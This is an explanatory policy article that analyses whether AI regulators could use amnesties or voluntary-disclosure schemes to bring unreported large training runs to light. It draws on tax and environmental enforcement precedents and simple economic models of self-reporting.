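# Amnesty and voluntary disclosure for unreported large-scale AI development

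## What is undisclosed compute-intensive AI development, and who has to report it?

Undisclosed compute-intensive AI development is the training of large AI models by developers who have not told the authorities about it, as the law requires. The obligation is recent. The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024, and California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that identify developers by the amount of computation they use. A regulator enforcing such a law may eventually have to deal with developers who passed the threshold some time ago and didn't report it. It can search for them, or it can offer easier terms to those who come forward. Tax offices, environmental agencies and competition authorities have long made such offers. How well one would work for AI developers depends first on what they were supposed to report and why they didn't.

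### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two numbers. (A chip's speed is a different quantity, measured in FLOP per second.)

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives the usual reasons for legislators to care about how much computation goes into training a model. Models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm. A developer can estimate the figure before training starts, when the model's abilities can't yet be tested. Outsiders such as a cloud provider can check it without seeing the model's design. Compute also costs money, so a high threshold leaves small firms alone. The study also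 notes that compute is becoming a worse proxy, because better algorithms achieve the same results with less compute every year and some recent gains come from letting a model work longer on its answers after training. It still rates compute above every other measure available before a model's release.

The calculation from hardware is a multiplication:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × share of the peak achieved × training time

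A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents (the H100 is an Nvidia chip used as a common unit for comparing clusters) performs 10^19 operations per second if each chip delivers an effective 10^15 FLOP per second. At that rate, it reaches 10^25 FLOP in a million seconds, or about 12 days, and 10^26 FLOP in about 116 days. The laws below use these two totals as thresholds.

An effective speed of 10^15 FLOP per second per chip is optimistic, because it is close to the H100's theoretical peak with 16-bit numbers. Language-model training typically achieves between 20 and 60 per cent of the peak, according to Erben and colleagues. At those rates, the same cluster needs 19 to 58 days to reach 10^25 FLOP and 193 to 579 days to reach 10^26. Developers can roughly halve those times by training with 8-bit numbers, and can shorten them further by buying more chips. xAI's cluster in Memphis held 100,000 H100s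 by July 2024, and a cluster of that size would pass 10^26 FLOP in 12 days if each chip ran at 10^15 FLOP per second.

A second method estimates training compute by multiplying six by the number of active parameters (the adjustable numbers a model uses at each step) and by the number of training tokens (the fragments of text it learns from). For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, this gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6 per cent below the 4.06 × 10^25 given by a more detailed calculation. When some inputs are guesses, the hardware method and the parameter method can differ by a factor of two. A developer acting in good faith could therefore get 7 × 10^24 FLOP from one method and 1.4 × 10^25 from the other, with the European threshold between them.

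Deciding which compute to count is harder than measuring it. Many developers train models partly on text written by other models. Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute used to generate that text, but Recital 111 of the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that raise a model's capabilities and so belong in the total. It is also unclear whether a model made by combining ten models of 10^25 FLOP each should count as 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues recommend the lower figure as a default but acknowledge that a developer could use this rule to hide compute. New York has settled part of this by statute. Under New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which set the state's current rules, the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer.

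### The duties in December 2026

Of the reporting duties, the European one most resembles filing a tax return. Under Article 52(1) of the AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing 10^25 FLOP of training compute, or of learning that it will. The law then presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", and the provider must evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure it against theft or tampering.

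Erben and colleagues place the point at which a provider "knows" between a few days and two weeks before training begins, when it has fixed the configuration and committed the chips. Training then usually takes two to six months, so a provider that counts from the end of training could believe it is on time when, on their reading, it is months late.

According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the Commission's AI Office has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began to apply. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The firm describes no separate scale for late notification, but reports that the Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers if those fail. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply.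 This is the closest any of these laws comes to a grace period, but it depends on when the model went on the market and doesn't require the provider to admit a violation.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained or begun to train a broad, general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, if the model is developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. "Large" frontier developers, whose revenue combined with that of their affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, have heavier duties, including registration. The state opened its registration portal on 10 November, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that large developers must register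 by 1 January and that the Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit a week after the portal opened.

New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. After notice and a hearing, the responsible office can charge a developer $1,000 for each day without one, plus the contributions to the office's running costs that the developer would have owed. The daily penalties for a full year would total $365,000, less than 0.1% of the smallest revenue that triggers the disclosure requirement.

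When a large developer fails to transmit a required document, the Attorney General can separately seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The provision's wording could well cover a missing registration too. An amendment lowered these maximums from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

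The section on registration contains no grace period. Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) describes the weeks between November and January as time for companies to adapt, but this period ends when the duty begins. A state spokesperson declined to give details about what happens to a company that misses the date, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

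California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the same thresholds of 10^26 FLOP and $500 million. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, sets out the law's duties. Large developers must publish a safety framework. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every quarter, of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The fine for a large developer is at most $1 million per violation. The guide lists no requirement to register or to report a particular training run, so developers have no registration deadline to miss. The Paypers, writing after New York's portal opened, describes California's duties the same way.

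Illinois' SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027. It resembles the other two state laws but adds independent compliance audits. Neither The Paypers nor Infobae mentions any concession for late filers.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, told the US Commerce Department to make companies report training runs above 10^26 operations and computing clusters with a theoretical capacity above 10^20 FLOP per second, roughly that of 100,000 H100 chips. In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would have made these reports quarterly. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the Bureau had issued a final rule, and it appears not to have issued one since.

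Of these laws, only the European one clearly requires a developer to report a particular model because of its training compute. New York requires a statement identifying the developer, its offices, its main owners and three contacts, although the state office may ask for more. In California, a developer that tries to stay hidden breaks the law by not publishing its framework or not sending its summaries. An "undeclared run" in the strict sense, meaning a training run above the threshold that the developer never reported, is therefore mainly a European offence, and the closest American equivalent is a developer's failure to declare itself.

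### Undeclared, under-reported and lawfully secret

Erben and colleagues distinguish two ways of breaking the European rule. A provider can under-report a run by stating less compute than it used, perhaps to stay below 10^25, or it can fail to declare the run at all.

Under-reporting is easier for the regulator to investigate than an undeclared run. An under-reporter has given its name and a compute figure, and the Commission can ask for the chip counts, training time, parameters and tokens behind that figure. Under the study's proposal, a gap of more than a factor of ten between the hardware estimate and the parameter estimate would count as evidence of non-compliance. With an undeclared run, the regulator has no figure to test and must first find out that the run took place. Counting the filings will not help much, because nobody knows how many there should be. The study's projections of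 how many models would exceed 10^25 FLOP ranged from 25 to 2,007 across three dates between August 2025 and August 2026.

A lot of secret AI development breaks no law. Suppose an American company trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and never offers it in Europe. The model is above the European threshold, but the European duties apply only to models on the European market. The training run is also too small to fall under New York's or California's rules, so the company doesn't have to report it to anyone.

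The revenue test leaves a wider gap. A start-up with investors' money and $100 million in revenue could train a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP in New York and would count as a frontier developer, but not a large one. It would not have to register or send quarterly summaries. It would have to publish a report when it released the model and file an incident report if something went badly wrong, but until then it could lawfully disclose nothing. The New York act also exempts accredited universities in the state to the extent that they do academic research on AI models.

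A large developer is less able to do this. Its quarterly summaries in both states concern internal use, so keeping a model in-house does not by itself hide it from the regulator. But the developer only has to summarize whatever assessment it has made, not provide a full list of its models.

An amnesty does not benefit developers who had no legal duty to report, because they have committed no violation. If a regulator wants them to report, the legislature has to extend the duty to them.

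### Four kinds of non-reporter

Developers who owe a report but have not made one can be in very different positions. The four kinds below are possible cases, and no regulator appears to have published a count of any of them.

Some developers fail to report because they don't know they have to. They will usually know how much compute they used, because it is expensive enough that any major developer tracks it carefully, as Erben and colleagues point out. But they may not realize that the law applies to them. For example, a firm outside Europe may have gained European customers, or a company may have become "large" when a richer one bought it. Such ignorance is more plausible at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^26. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour and the generous speed used earlier, 10^25 FLOP costs about $5.6 million, which a firm without a compliance department can spend, while 10^26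 FLOP costs about $56 million.

Other developers know the rule but have miscounted their compute or dispute how to count it, so they believe, or claim, that they fall below the threshold. Many of them will have a reasonable argument, because counting methods can differ by a factor of two and there are open questions about synthetic data and merged models. Some will have chosen their argument because it puts them below the threshold, and outsiders will find it hard to tell them from those who sincerely believe it.

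Other developers know they must report but choose not to. They may want to avoid the evaluations and security work that follow a report, or to keep a model's design and training data away from officials who might leak them. A company that missed the duty in good faith joins this group if its lawyers later tell it about the duty and it still doesn't report.

The last kind is the covert state-backed project, where secrecy is part of the purpose. A government that pays for the training can also pay the fine, and it may be able to keep foreign regulators out. The project may also have obtained its chips in breach of export controls, in which case declaring the training run would mean admitting the breach.

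Lawyers call a violation wilful when the violator knew of the duty and chose to break it, as silent developers and covert projects do. They call it non-wilful when the cause was ignorance or error, as with unaware developers and honest miscounters. Many disclosure programmes in other fields depend on this distinction, and an AI regulator would often have to rely on the developer's own account of what it knew to decide which kind of violation occurred.

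### Amnesty, penalty and principal

An amnesty lets anyone who declares a past violation within a set window escape some or all of its consequences. A voluntary-disclosure programme is a standing arrangement that reduces sanctions for those who report their own violation before the authorities catch them. The consequences of a violation are the penalty and the principal. The penalty is what the state imposes for breaking a duty, such as a fine or a prosecution. The principal is what the person would have owed had they met the duty on time, such as the tax itself in a tax case, or the notification, risk assessment and security measures required of an AI developer.

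New York's registration section already makes this split on a small scale. The $1,000 a day is a penalty, while the unpaid contributions to the office's costs are principal, which the company would have owed anyway. But most of what a missing developer owes is work, and some of that work loses its value with delay. A risk assessment due before a model's release cannot serve the same purpose if it is done a year later.

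No government appears to have offered AI developers an amnesty or a voluntary-disclosure programme. The European transition period and New York's weeks of early registration give everyone time to comply with a new duty, whereas an amnesty is for people who have already broken one. The evidence on how amnesties and voluntary disclosure work therefore comes from other fields, where there are often far more violators than there are developers of frontier models, and what they owe is often money.

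## When does it pay to report oneself?

Economists treat self-reporting as a choice between accepting a certain penalty now and staying silent, which brings a much larger penalty but only if the authorities find out. Regulators can't use this theory to predict how many AI developers would come forward, because nobody knows how likely those developers think discovery is, but they can use it to identify offers that have almost no chance of working.

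### Paying the expected fine

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) sets out the standard model. People choose whether to commit a harmful act, and their gains from it vary. The authority examines each person with probability p, and an examination always reveals the truth. Violators it finds pay a fine, F. A risk-neutral person, who cares only about average outcomes, commits the act if their gain is at least the expected fine, p × F.

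The authority then offers anyone who confesses a smaller fine, s, and no examination. Violators confess if s is no more than p × F. Kaplow and Shavell set s exactly equal to p × F. A violator then loses the same amount on average whether or not they confess, so the same people commit the act as before. But the authority no longer spends money examining those who confess.

Suppose a regulator oversees 1,000 firms, 100 of which break a rule. It examines 200 firms, or 20 per cent, and fines violators €1 million each, so it catches about 20 and collects €20 million. If it also offers a reduced fine of €200,000 to firms that confess, all 100 violators do, and it still collects €20 million. It then has to examine only 20 per cent of the other 900 firms, or 180. Part of the saving goes on the paperwork of settling 100 cases instead of 20. Arun Malik, working independently on pollution control, also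 found in 1993 that a regulator can get the same compliance more cheaply if it doesn't have to audit firms that confess.

The discount should be larger when detection is less likely. If the chance of detection is 20%, a confessor should pay a fifth of the full fine, and if it is 80%, four-fifths. Kaplow and Shavell think many real schemes reduce fines too little, even where the chance of punishment is far below certainty.

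Kaplow and Shavell point out that this saving depends on how the authority looks for violations. When it examines firms one by one, each confession leaves one fewer firm to examine. When it posts officers to watch for violations, as police do at the roadside, confessions may save nothing because the officers have to be there anyway. A search for undeclared training runs would probably involve a lot of watching, for example of chip sales and data centres, and an AI regulator would have to keep watching however many developers had confessed.

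Innes (1999), in *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement*, identifies a benefit of self-reporting that carries over better to AI. A polluter that stays silent cleans up only if the regulator catches it, while one that reports can start right away. Similarly, if a developer has trained a powerful model without the required protection against theft, reporting means the security work starts now, when it might otherwise never happen and the model could be stolen in the meantime.

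The model also assumes that the regulator will keep its promise to examine firms that stay silent, which it may find hard to do. In the example, every silent firm is innocent, and the regulator still examines 180 of them. If it stopped, violators could safely stay silent, and the next one wouldn't confess. Gould and Rablen (2016), in *Voluntary Disclosure Schemes for Offshore Tax Evasion*, reject this assumption for tax authorities and build a model without it. An AI regulator with a small staff would face the same temptation to stop examining silent firms once the confessions had come in.

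### A developer's calculation

Kaplow and Shavell's violator only has to pay. A developer with an undeclared run also has to do the work it skipped. If that work costs C, a risk-neutral developer reports when

s + C ≤ p(F + C)

The left side is the cost of reporting, which is the reduced fine plus the overdue work. The right side is the expected cost of staying silent. If a regulator finds the run, it will impose the full fine and also demand the overdue work.

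Suppose a developer has a turnover of €2 billion and its overdue work would cost €20 million. The maximum European fine, 3 per cent of turnover, would be €60 million.

| Detection probability | Expected cost of silence | Highest fine the developer would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | €8 million | None: reporting costs €20 million even if the regulator waives the fine |
| 25% | €20 million | €0 |
| 40% | €32 million | €12 million |
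| 60% | €48 million | €28 million |

If the chance of detection is 10 per cent, the regulator would have to pay the developer €12 million to make it report. Waiving the whole fine is enough only when the chance is at least 25 per cent. At 40 per cent, the developer would accept a fine of up to €12 million. Kaplow and Shavell's formula gives €24 million because it leaves out the cost of the overdue work, C. A regulator could lower C by forgiving part of that work, but it would give up some of what it wanted from the developer.

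The result is sensitive to F, which should be the fine the developer expects, not the legal maximum. The European AI Office prefers to begin with compliance dialogues, so a developer might reasonably expect a quarter of the maximum, or €15 million. A full waiver would then work only at 57 per cent or above. The threshold is the same for a company with a turnover below €500 million that expects the maximum fine, which is €15 million for a company of that size. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine is €1.5 billion and a waiver works at just over 1 per cent.

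American fines give a developer much less reason to report itself. If it had $20 million of overdue compliance work and faced a single New York or Californian fine of $1 million, it would need to be about 95 per cent sure of being discovered before reporting itself to have the fine waived was worthwhile. A large developer that had only failed to register in New York would have much less work to catch up on. If that work cost $100,000 and the fine was the same, reporting would be worthwhile at a 9 per cent chance of discovery.

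In all these cases p is the developer's own estimate, and developers with equal fines and equal overdue work can estimate it very differently. Kaplow and Shavell give this as one reason some violators stay silent under any realistic offer, because they know from their own circumstances that detection is unlikely. A waiver would therefore tend to attract developers who already expected the regulator to find them. The best-hidden developers would have the least reason to accept, and the regulator may also know the least about them.

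### Why would anyone join an amnesty?

With a full waiver, s is zero and the developer reports if C ≤ p(F + C). But the same condition determines whether it would have complied on time. A developer that put p at 40 per cent would have done the €20 million of work, because hiding the run had an expected cost of €32 million. A developer that put p at 10 per cent would have hidden the run, and would turn down the amnesty for the same reason. So if nothing has changed since the violation, only developers that had no reason to break the rule would accept the amnesty.

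In *The desirability of a permanent tax amnesty*, Andreoni (1991) observes that under perfect certainty no rational person would plan to accept an amnesty, because it gives them nothing they couldn't have had by filing honestly. Yet people do accept them, and Andreoni reports that New York State's tax amnesty raised $401 million.

His answer is bad luck. People in his model choose how much income to hide before they know how the year will go, and some then suffer a loss they couldn't insure against. A poorer person is usually less willing to gamble, so someone who was comfortable with the risk of an audit may now prefer to pay the tax. The amnesty lets them do that, so it works as a crude form of insurance for evaders.

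Malik and Schwab (1991), in *The Economics of Tax Amnesties*, suggest that when people file their taxes, they don't yet know how much evasion will bother them. Some find that it bothers them a lot, and the amnesty lets them be more honest.

A third answer, from Bayer, Oberhofer and Winner's *The Occurrence of Tax Amnesties* (2014), assumes that taxpayers give little weight to a distant fine but fear it more as it approaches. In this model, they know this about themselves and plan from the start to declare less now and more later, if the government offers an amnesty. Taxpayers who give future fines full weight never join the amnesty. Bayer and colleagues also mention an older explanation by Graetz and Wilde, in which detection also brings fines for earlier years of non-filing.

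These models describe individuals, and a company can diversify, borrow and take legal advice in ways that a taxpayer often can't. Still, similar changes could happen to an AI developer. A start-up running short of cash may not survive a large fine that it once thought worth risking. New executives may inherit a hidden training run and be less comfortable with the secrecy than their predecessors were. A developer that has begun reporting its newer models may worry that officials will ask about the older ones, which is close to Graetz and Wilde's case.

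The puzzle is weaker for AI than for tax. A tax evader's main gain is the unpaid tax, which an amnesty normally takes back. An AI developer that skips the required work may also get its model to market sooner, and it keeps that advantage after it confesses. Suppose the head start is worth €15 million and p is 40 per cent. Hiding the run then has an expected net cost of €17 million (€32 million less the €15 million gain), compared with €20 million for complying. If the regulator later offers an unexpected waiver, the developer accepts, because accepting costs €20 million and staying silent costs an expected €32 million. Both decisions are rational without any other change in its circumstances.

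If the developer had expected the waiver, hiding the run would have looked even better, because it could have planned to take the €15 million, do the work late and pay no fine. Malik and Schwab find that taxpayers declare less income as an amnesty becomes more likely. Andreoni finds the same effect on cheating but is less worried by it, because the people who cheat more are those likely to come forward later. In Dominika Langenmayr's study of an American programme for offshore accounts, evasion appears to have risen after the programme began.

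### Offers that follow new data

The easiest way to resolve the puzzle is to change p. Since the 2000s, tax authorities have used court orders, informants and treaties to obtain data on offshore bank accounts, and have then given account holders a limited time to confess for a reduced fine. In Gould and Rablen's 2016 model, evaders never confess under an ordinary amnesty but may do so under one of these schemes, because the authority has learned something since they hid the money. Similarly, a developer could correctly judge p to be 10 per cent when it hides a training run, and still be right to accept a full waiver after a data leak raises p to 30 per cent.

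The authority also has to decide whom to tell. Gould and Rablen's *Offshore Voluntary Disclosure Schemes* describes how the Swiss authorities agreed to give the US Internal Revenue Service the names of about 4,450 American clients of the bank UBS. The agency had UBS write to a wider group of its clients, and negotiated a clause that kept the selection criteria secret until the disclosure deadline had passed, so that clients couldn't work out whether they were on the list.

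The arithmetic for AI would be similar. Imagine that 20 developers with undeclared runs all bought chips from one reseller, and that a regulator has obtained records that will expose five of them. If it writes to all 20 without naming the five, each has a 25 per cent chance of being on the list, which is just enough for a full waiver to work in the earlier example. If it writes only to the five, they will expect near-certain detection and accept a much higher fine, but the other 15 may conclude that they are safe. With 40 developers and records that still expose only five, the chance falls to 12.5 per cent, which is too low for a letter to all of them to persuade any to report.

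Some recipients will have done nothing wrong. An offshore account can be legal, and so can a large cluster, which may be serving customers' requests instead of training a model. In Gould and Rablen's 2016 model, people can confess or declare that they are honest, and the authority then decides whom to audit. Honest account holders benefit from being able to identify themselves, because it makes a burdensome audit less likely. A discount for confessing is worth offering only if evaders would find it hard to fake evidence of honesty. If faking is easy and evasion is attractive enough, the best scheme gives no discount. For an AI regulator, the case for a discount would therefore depend on how hard it is to forge a plausible record of what thousands of chips were doing for several months. A regulator should also consider that, under some conditions in the model, introducing a scheme increases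 illegal offshore evasion.

Violators also have to believe that the authority will honour the discount. Gould and Rablen argue that tax authorities keep such promises because breaking one would damage their later schemes. An AI regulator running its first scheme has no record of keeping them, so it would probably need to put the terms in a binding rule.

### Risk, doubt and costs the regulator can't waive

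Risk aversion makes reporting more attractive. At p = 20% the invented developer's expected cost of silence is €16 million, so a risk-neutral company would refuse to report at a cost of €20 million. A company willing to pay at least €4 million to remove the uncertainty would accept. Kaplow and Shavell count the removal of risk as a benefit in its own right. But the effect is likely to be weak for a large company that can absorb a €60 million fine. In Bayer and colleagues' model, people also discount a distant punishment, which gives them less reason to report.

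Doubt about whether the duty applies makes reporting less attractive. Suppose a developer's lawyers see a 50 per cent chance that synthetic data would push its run over the European threshold. If the developer stays silent, it pays a penalty only if the regulator both finds the run and wins the argument, which halves the expected cost of silence. If reporting means conceding the point, a full waiver makes reporting worthwhile only when the chance of detection, p, is at least 50 per cent, rather than 25 per cent. The figure returns to 25 per cent if the developer can ask for a ruling without admitting anything and does the compliance work only if it loses. Developers who have never heard of the duty aren't making this calculation, so a letter explaining the rule will do more for them than a reduced penalty.

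A developer in doubt may also avoid checking whether it missed a duty, because an internal review that finds a violation turns an innocent mistake into a known one and leaves documents that a regulator or plaintiff could use later. Because estimates of training compute are imprecise, a regulator may also accuse developers who were below the threshold all along. Kaplow and Shavell show that if all real violators confess, everyone the authority punishes for staying silent is innocent.

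The formula treats the company as one person, but the people inside it can have different interests. At p = 40%, a full waiver saves the invented company an expected €12 million. The executive who decided to hide the run may lose their job over the disclosure and receive none of that saving. Angelucci and Han, who model crime inside companies, note that corporate reporting schemes often protect the employees involved as well as reduce the company's sanctions. Schemes for employees who report on their own are rarer and differ in how they treat the company. When several people could report the same violation, each also has to consider that another may report it first.

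The largest gap in the formula is the cost that no AI regulator can waive. A public admission may lead to lawsuits. A waiver from the European Commission doesn't bind New York's Attorney General, and documents handed to officials may reveal trade secrets. Call these outside costs X, and assume that the developer suffers them if it reports or if the regulator finds the run. The condition becomes

s + C + X ≤ p(F + C + X)

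If X is €40 million, a full waiver gives a developer reason to report only when p is at least 50 per cent. The developer that would have accepted a €12 million fine at 40 per cent would therefore not report even with a full waiver. If the developer trained its model on smuggled chips, X also includes the cost of any action export-control authorities might take against it. If X is €540 million, the developer would need to be at least 90 per cent sure of discovery before it accepted a full waiver.

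## Should a scheme forgive the penalty, or also the duty that was missed?

A regulator can waive a developer's fine and excuse some of the overdue work, but it can't waive the developer's outside costs. Forgiving work as well as the fine would persuade more developers to come forward, but the forgiven work would stay undone. Tax authorities have granted both kinds of relief for decades, and in tax the two are easy to tell apart.

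### What tax authorities have forgiven

A tax evader who is caught usually owes the unpaid tax, interest and a fine, and may also face prosecution. The OECD's *Update on Voluntary Disclosure Programmes* (2015), a survey of 47 countries, treats these four consequences separately, and a government can forgive each in full, in part or not at all. The tax is the principal. Interest is closer to the principal than to a penalty because it compensates the state for late payment, although some countries set the rate high enough to punish.

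The OECD's rule is that tax evaders who come forward should pay more than if they had complied from the start, but less than if they had been caught. The upper limit gives them a reason to confess. The lower limit matters because honest taxpayers may start evading too if they see evaders end up better off.

Permanent programmes mostly keep to the lower limit because they collect the full tax. Nineteen of the 47 countries reduce the fine to nil for people who disclose, so interest is all they pay beyond the tax itself. Jersey also waives the interest, so a discloser there pays the same amount as someone who paid on time, only later. Some temporary programmes reduce the tax as well, which the OECD regards as a form of amnesty. *Coming Clean on Your Taxes* (Beer and de Mooij, 2023) calls schemes that charge less than the tax owed "extensive amnesties".

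Published rates are hard to compare, because some governments charge a percentage of the hidden assets and others a percentage of the hidden income or the unpaid tax. The table therefore applies each scheme's main terms to the same invented account, as if it had qualified everywhere. The owner hides €1 million on which they have already paid tax. It earns €40,000 a year for eight years, which they spend. The tax on those earnings would have been 30 per cent, so they owe €96,000. The terms for Argentina and the United States are those the OECD records.

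| Scheme | Charge | Bill on the invented account |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina, 2013–14 | Nothing, if the money goes into designated securities | €0 |
| Indonesia, 2016–17 | 2 to 10% of assets, depending on the date and on whether the money comes home | €20,000 to €100,000 |
| Italy, Scudo Fiscale ("tax shield"), 2009 | 5% of assets | €50,000 |
| United States, streamlined procedure for residents, 2014 | Three years' tax, interest and 5% of the highest balance | €86,000 plus interest |
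| India, 1997 | 30% of hidden income, for individuals | €96,000 |
| Britain, Liechtenstein Disclosure Facility, 2009–15 | Full tax, interest and a fine of 10% of the tax | €105,600 plus interest |
| India, 2016 | 45% of hidden income | €144,000 |
| United States, offshore programme, 2012 | Eight years' tax, interest, 20% of the tax and 27.5% of the highest balance | €390,200 plus interest |

Italy forgave nearly half the principal on this account, and it could have forgiven much more. If the original €1 million had also been untaxed income, the tax owed would have been €396,000 and the charge would still have been €50,000.

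The American streamlined procedure, open to people who certified that their failure was non-wilful, reduced the fine and also forgave some of the principal. It collected only three years' tax, so people paid less in total than eight years' tax. A short look-back period forgives principal even if nobody announces it. An AI regulator would do something similar if it asked only about models still in use. That might be reasonable for a model the developer has deleted, but a retired model kept on a server can still be stolen.

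India's 1997 scheme forgave part of the tax in another way, through a valuation rule. The scheme charged 30 per cent, then the top rate for individuals, so participants were meant to pay the tax but escape interest, fines and prosecution. The rule let them declare older jewellery at 1987 prices, which cut the effective rate well below 30 per cent. The scheme raised about 100 billion rupees, and India's Comptroller and Auditor General condemned it as unfair to honest taxpayers. A 2016 scheme charged 45 per cent, made up of tax, a surcharge and a penalty. People declared roughly 670 billion rupees, on which they owed about 300 billion.

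Italy raised more than €5 billion from the 2009 scheme and its extension, and let participants stay anonymous. In late 2011 a new government put a further levy on assets that were still anonymous. Participants had thought the matter was closed, and anyone considering a later Italian offer would have reason to remember the levy. Indonesia collected about 114 trillion rupiah against a target of 165 trillion. Britain raised over £1 billion while charging the full tax for the years covered.

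The American offshore programmes had raised $8 billion by October 2015, according to the IRS's *Offshore Compliance Programs Generate $8 Billion* (2015). The main programme had the harshest terms in the table, and they became harsher. The charge on the highest balance rose from 20 per cent in 2009 to 25 and then 27.5, and from August 2014 it was 50 per cent for clients of banks already publicly under investigation. The schemes can't be ranked by these totals, because the countries differ in size and in how much money their residents had hidden. But the totals do show that a government can attract large sums without forgiving the tax when evaders expect to be found, and an AI regulator would have to create that expectation first.

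Beer and de Mooij give a theoretical reason why governments are tempted to forgive unpaid tax as well as penalties. In their model, the chance of detection rises after people have hidden their money, and the government then decides whether to offer a disclosure programme. If nobody expected the programme, a revenue-maximising government should charge a low penalty or even a negative one, which means forgiving part of the tax. If people did expect it, some who would have paid start to evade, and the programme is worth offering only if evasion does harm beyond the lost revenue.

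This exception favours generosity because, in the model, the harm ends when the evader comes clean. Undeclared AI development may well do such harm, but if a developer confesses and is then excused from securing its AI model, the danger to other people remains.

### The two parts of an environmental fine

Environmental law is closer to AI in this respect, because its duties also protect third parties. The US Environmental Protection Agency calculates a civil fine in two parts. One reflects how serious the violation was, which the agency calls its "gravity", and the other recovers the economic benefit the violator gained by not complying.

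If capital costs 8 per cent a year, a factory that installs a $1 million filter two years late saves about $160,000 by keeping the money for longer. If the filter costs $50,000 a year to run, the factory also saves $100,000 in running costs. The economic benefit of the delay is therefore about $260,000, and the agency might add $500,000 for the gravity of the violation.

The EPA's audit policy, as the agency described it in January 2021, waives the entire gravity part of the penalty for a company that finds its violation through a systematic audit, reports it promptly and meets the other conditions. It waives 75 per cent if only the systematic audit is missing. The agency keeps the right to collect the economic benefit of the violation, and in practice does so when the sum is significant. Its long-standing reason is that competitors who paid to comply on time shouldn't be at a disadvantage.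 EPA (1995) asked for comments on whether a company with an outstanding environmental management system should get credit against the economic benefit too.

The policy also requires the factory to install the filter, in most cases within 60 days of discovering the violation. It excludes violations that caused serious actual harm or may have presented an imminent and substantial danger. If the factory qualifies, disclosing can save it up to $500,000, but it can still owe the $260,000.

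This splits principal into the overdue act and the profit from being late, a distinction that the word "tax" tends to obscure. In tax, interest covers the profit. For an AI developer, the profit could be the larger part.

### What an AI developer owes

Notifying the regulator takes little effort, even late, and a scheme that excused it would have no purpose. A late notification is less useful, though, because the regulator has lost months in which it could have asked questions.

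The skipped work takes more effort to make up. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* list what providers must send to the AI Office, and a scheme could use that list to establish what a developer still owes. Besides the notification, it includes reports of serious incidents and, for companies that have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, a safety and security framework and a report on the model. Companies that haven't signed must explain how they intend to comply by other means. A developer can write most of these documents late, and it can still test the finished model and protect it against theft from now on. But it can't test the model as it was halfway through training unless it kept a copy from that stage, and it can't recover a model that someone has already stolen.

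A developer that skipped a six-month assessment may also have gained a commercial lead by winning customers who would otherwise have gone to a law-abiding rival. In the example from the previous chapter, the head start was worth €15 million and the overdue work cost €20 million. A calculation based only on delayed spending would miss most of the developer's gain, because putting off €20 million of work for a year at 10 per cent interest saves only €2 million. The American "economic benefit" is meant to include competitive advantage as well, but an official would find it much harder to estimate the gain from winning customers than the gain from buying a filter late.

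Whether the developer should have to give up the model itself is more contentious. On one view, the model is lawful property because the developer would usually have been allowed to train it if it had notified the regulator and taken precautions. The developer then only has to complete the overdue paperwork and safety work. On a harsher view, the developer shouldn't keep a model it made by breaking the rules.

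### From catch-up work to deletion

A regulator could require a developer that reports to do anything from completing the overdue work to destroying the model. The choice affects how likely discovery must be before a developer gains by reporting. The table continues the invented case, with a fine F of €60 million and a cost C of €20 million for the overdue work. It assumes that the regulator waives the whole fine for a developer that reports, that a hold on deployment lasts ten weeks and costs €2 million a week in lost profit, and that the model is worth €200 million.

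| Terms for a developer that reports | Cost of reporting | Cost if caught | Detection probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the overdue work | €10 million | €80 million | 12.5% |
| All the overdue work | €20 million | €80 million | 25% |
| All the work and surrender of the €15 million lead | €35 million | €95 million | 37% |
| All the work and a ten-week hold on deployment | €40 million | €100 million | 40% |
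| Deletion of the model | €200 million | €260 million | 77% |

The table is based on the assumption that, except for the forgiven half of the work, a developer the regulator catches loses everything a reporting developer loses and also pays the fine.

Catch-up work with a deadline is the mildest demand that leaves the duty intact, but the OECD rule shows its weakness. A developer that reports, pays no fine and spends €20 million on catch-up work, but keeps a lead worth €15 million, has a net cost of €5 million. That leaves it €15 million better off than a developer that spent €20 million complying on time.

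Making developers surrender their gains removes that advantage, but the perceived chance of discovery at which a developer would report is then much higher, at 37 per cent. The regulator also has to take the gains from developers it catches. If it took them only from those that reported, the figure would be 44 per cent, because the €15 million would act as an extra fine for reporting. A new regulator seems unlikely to be able both to calculate the gain convincingly and to make developers fear detection that much in its first years.

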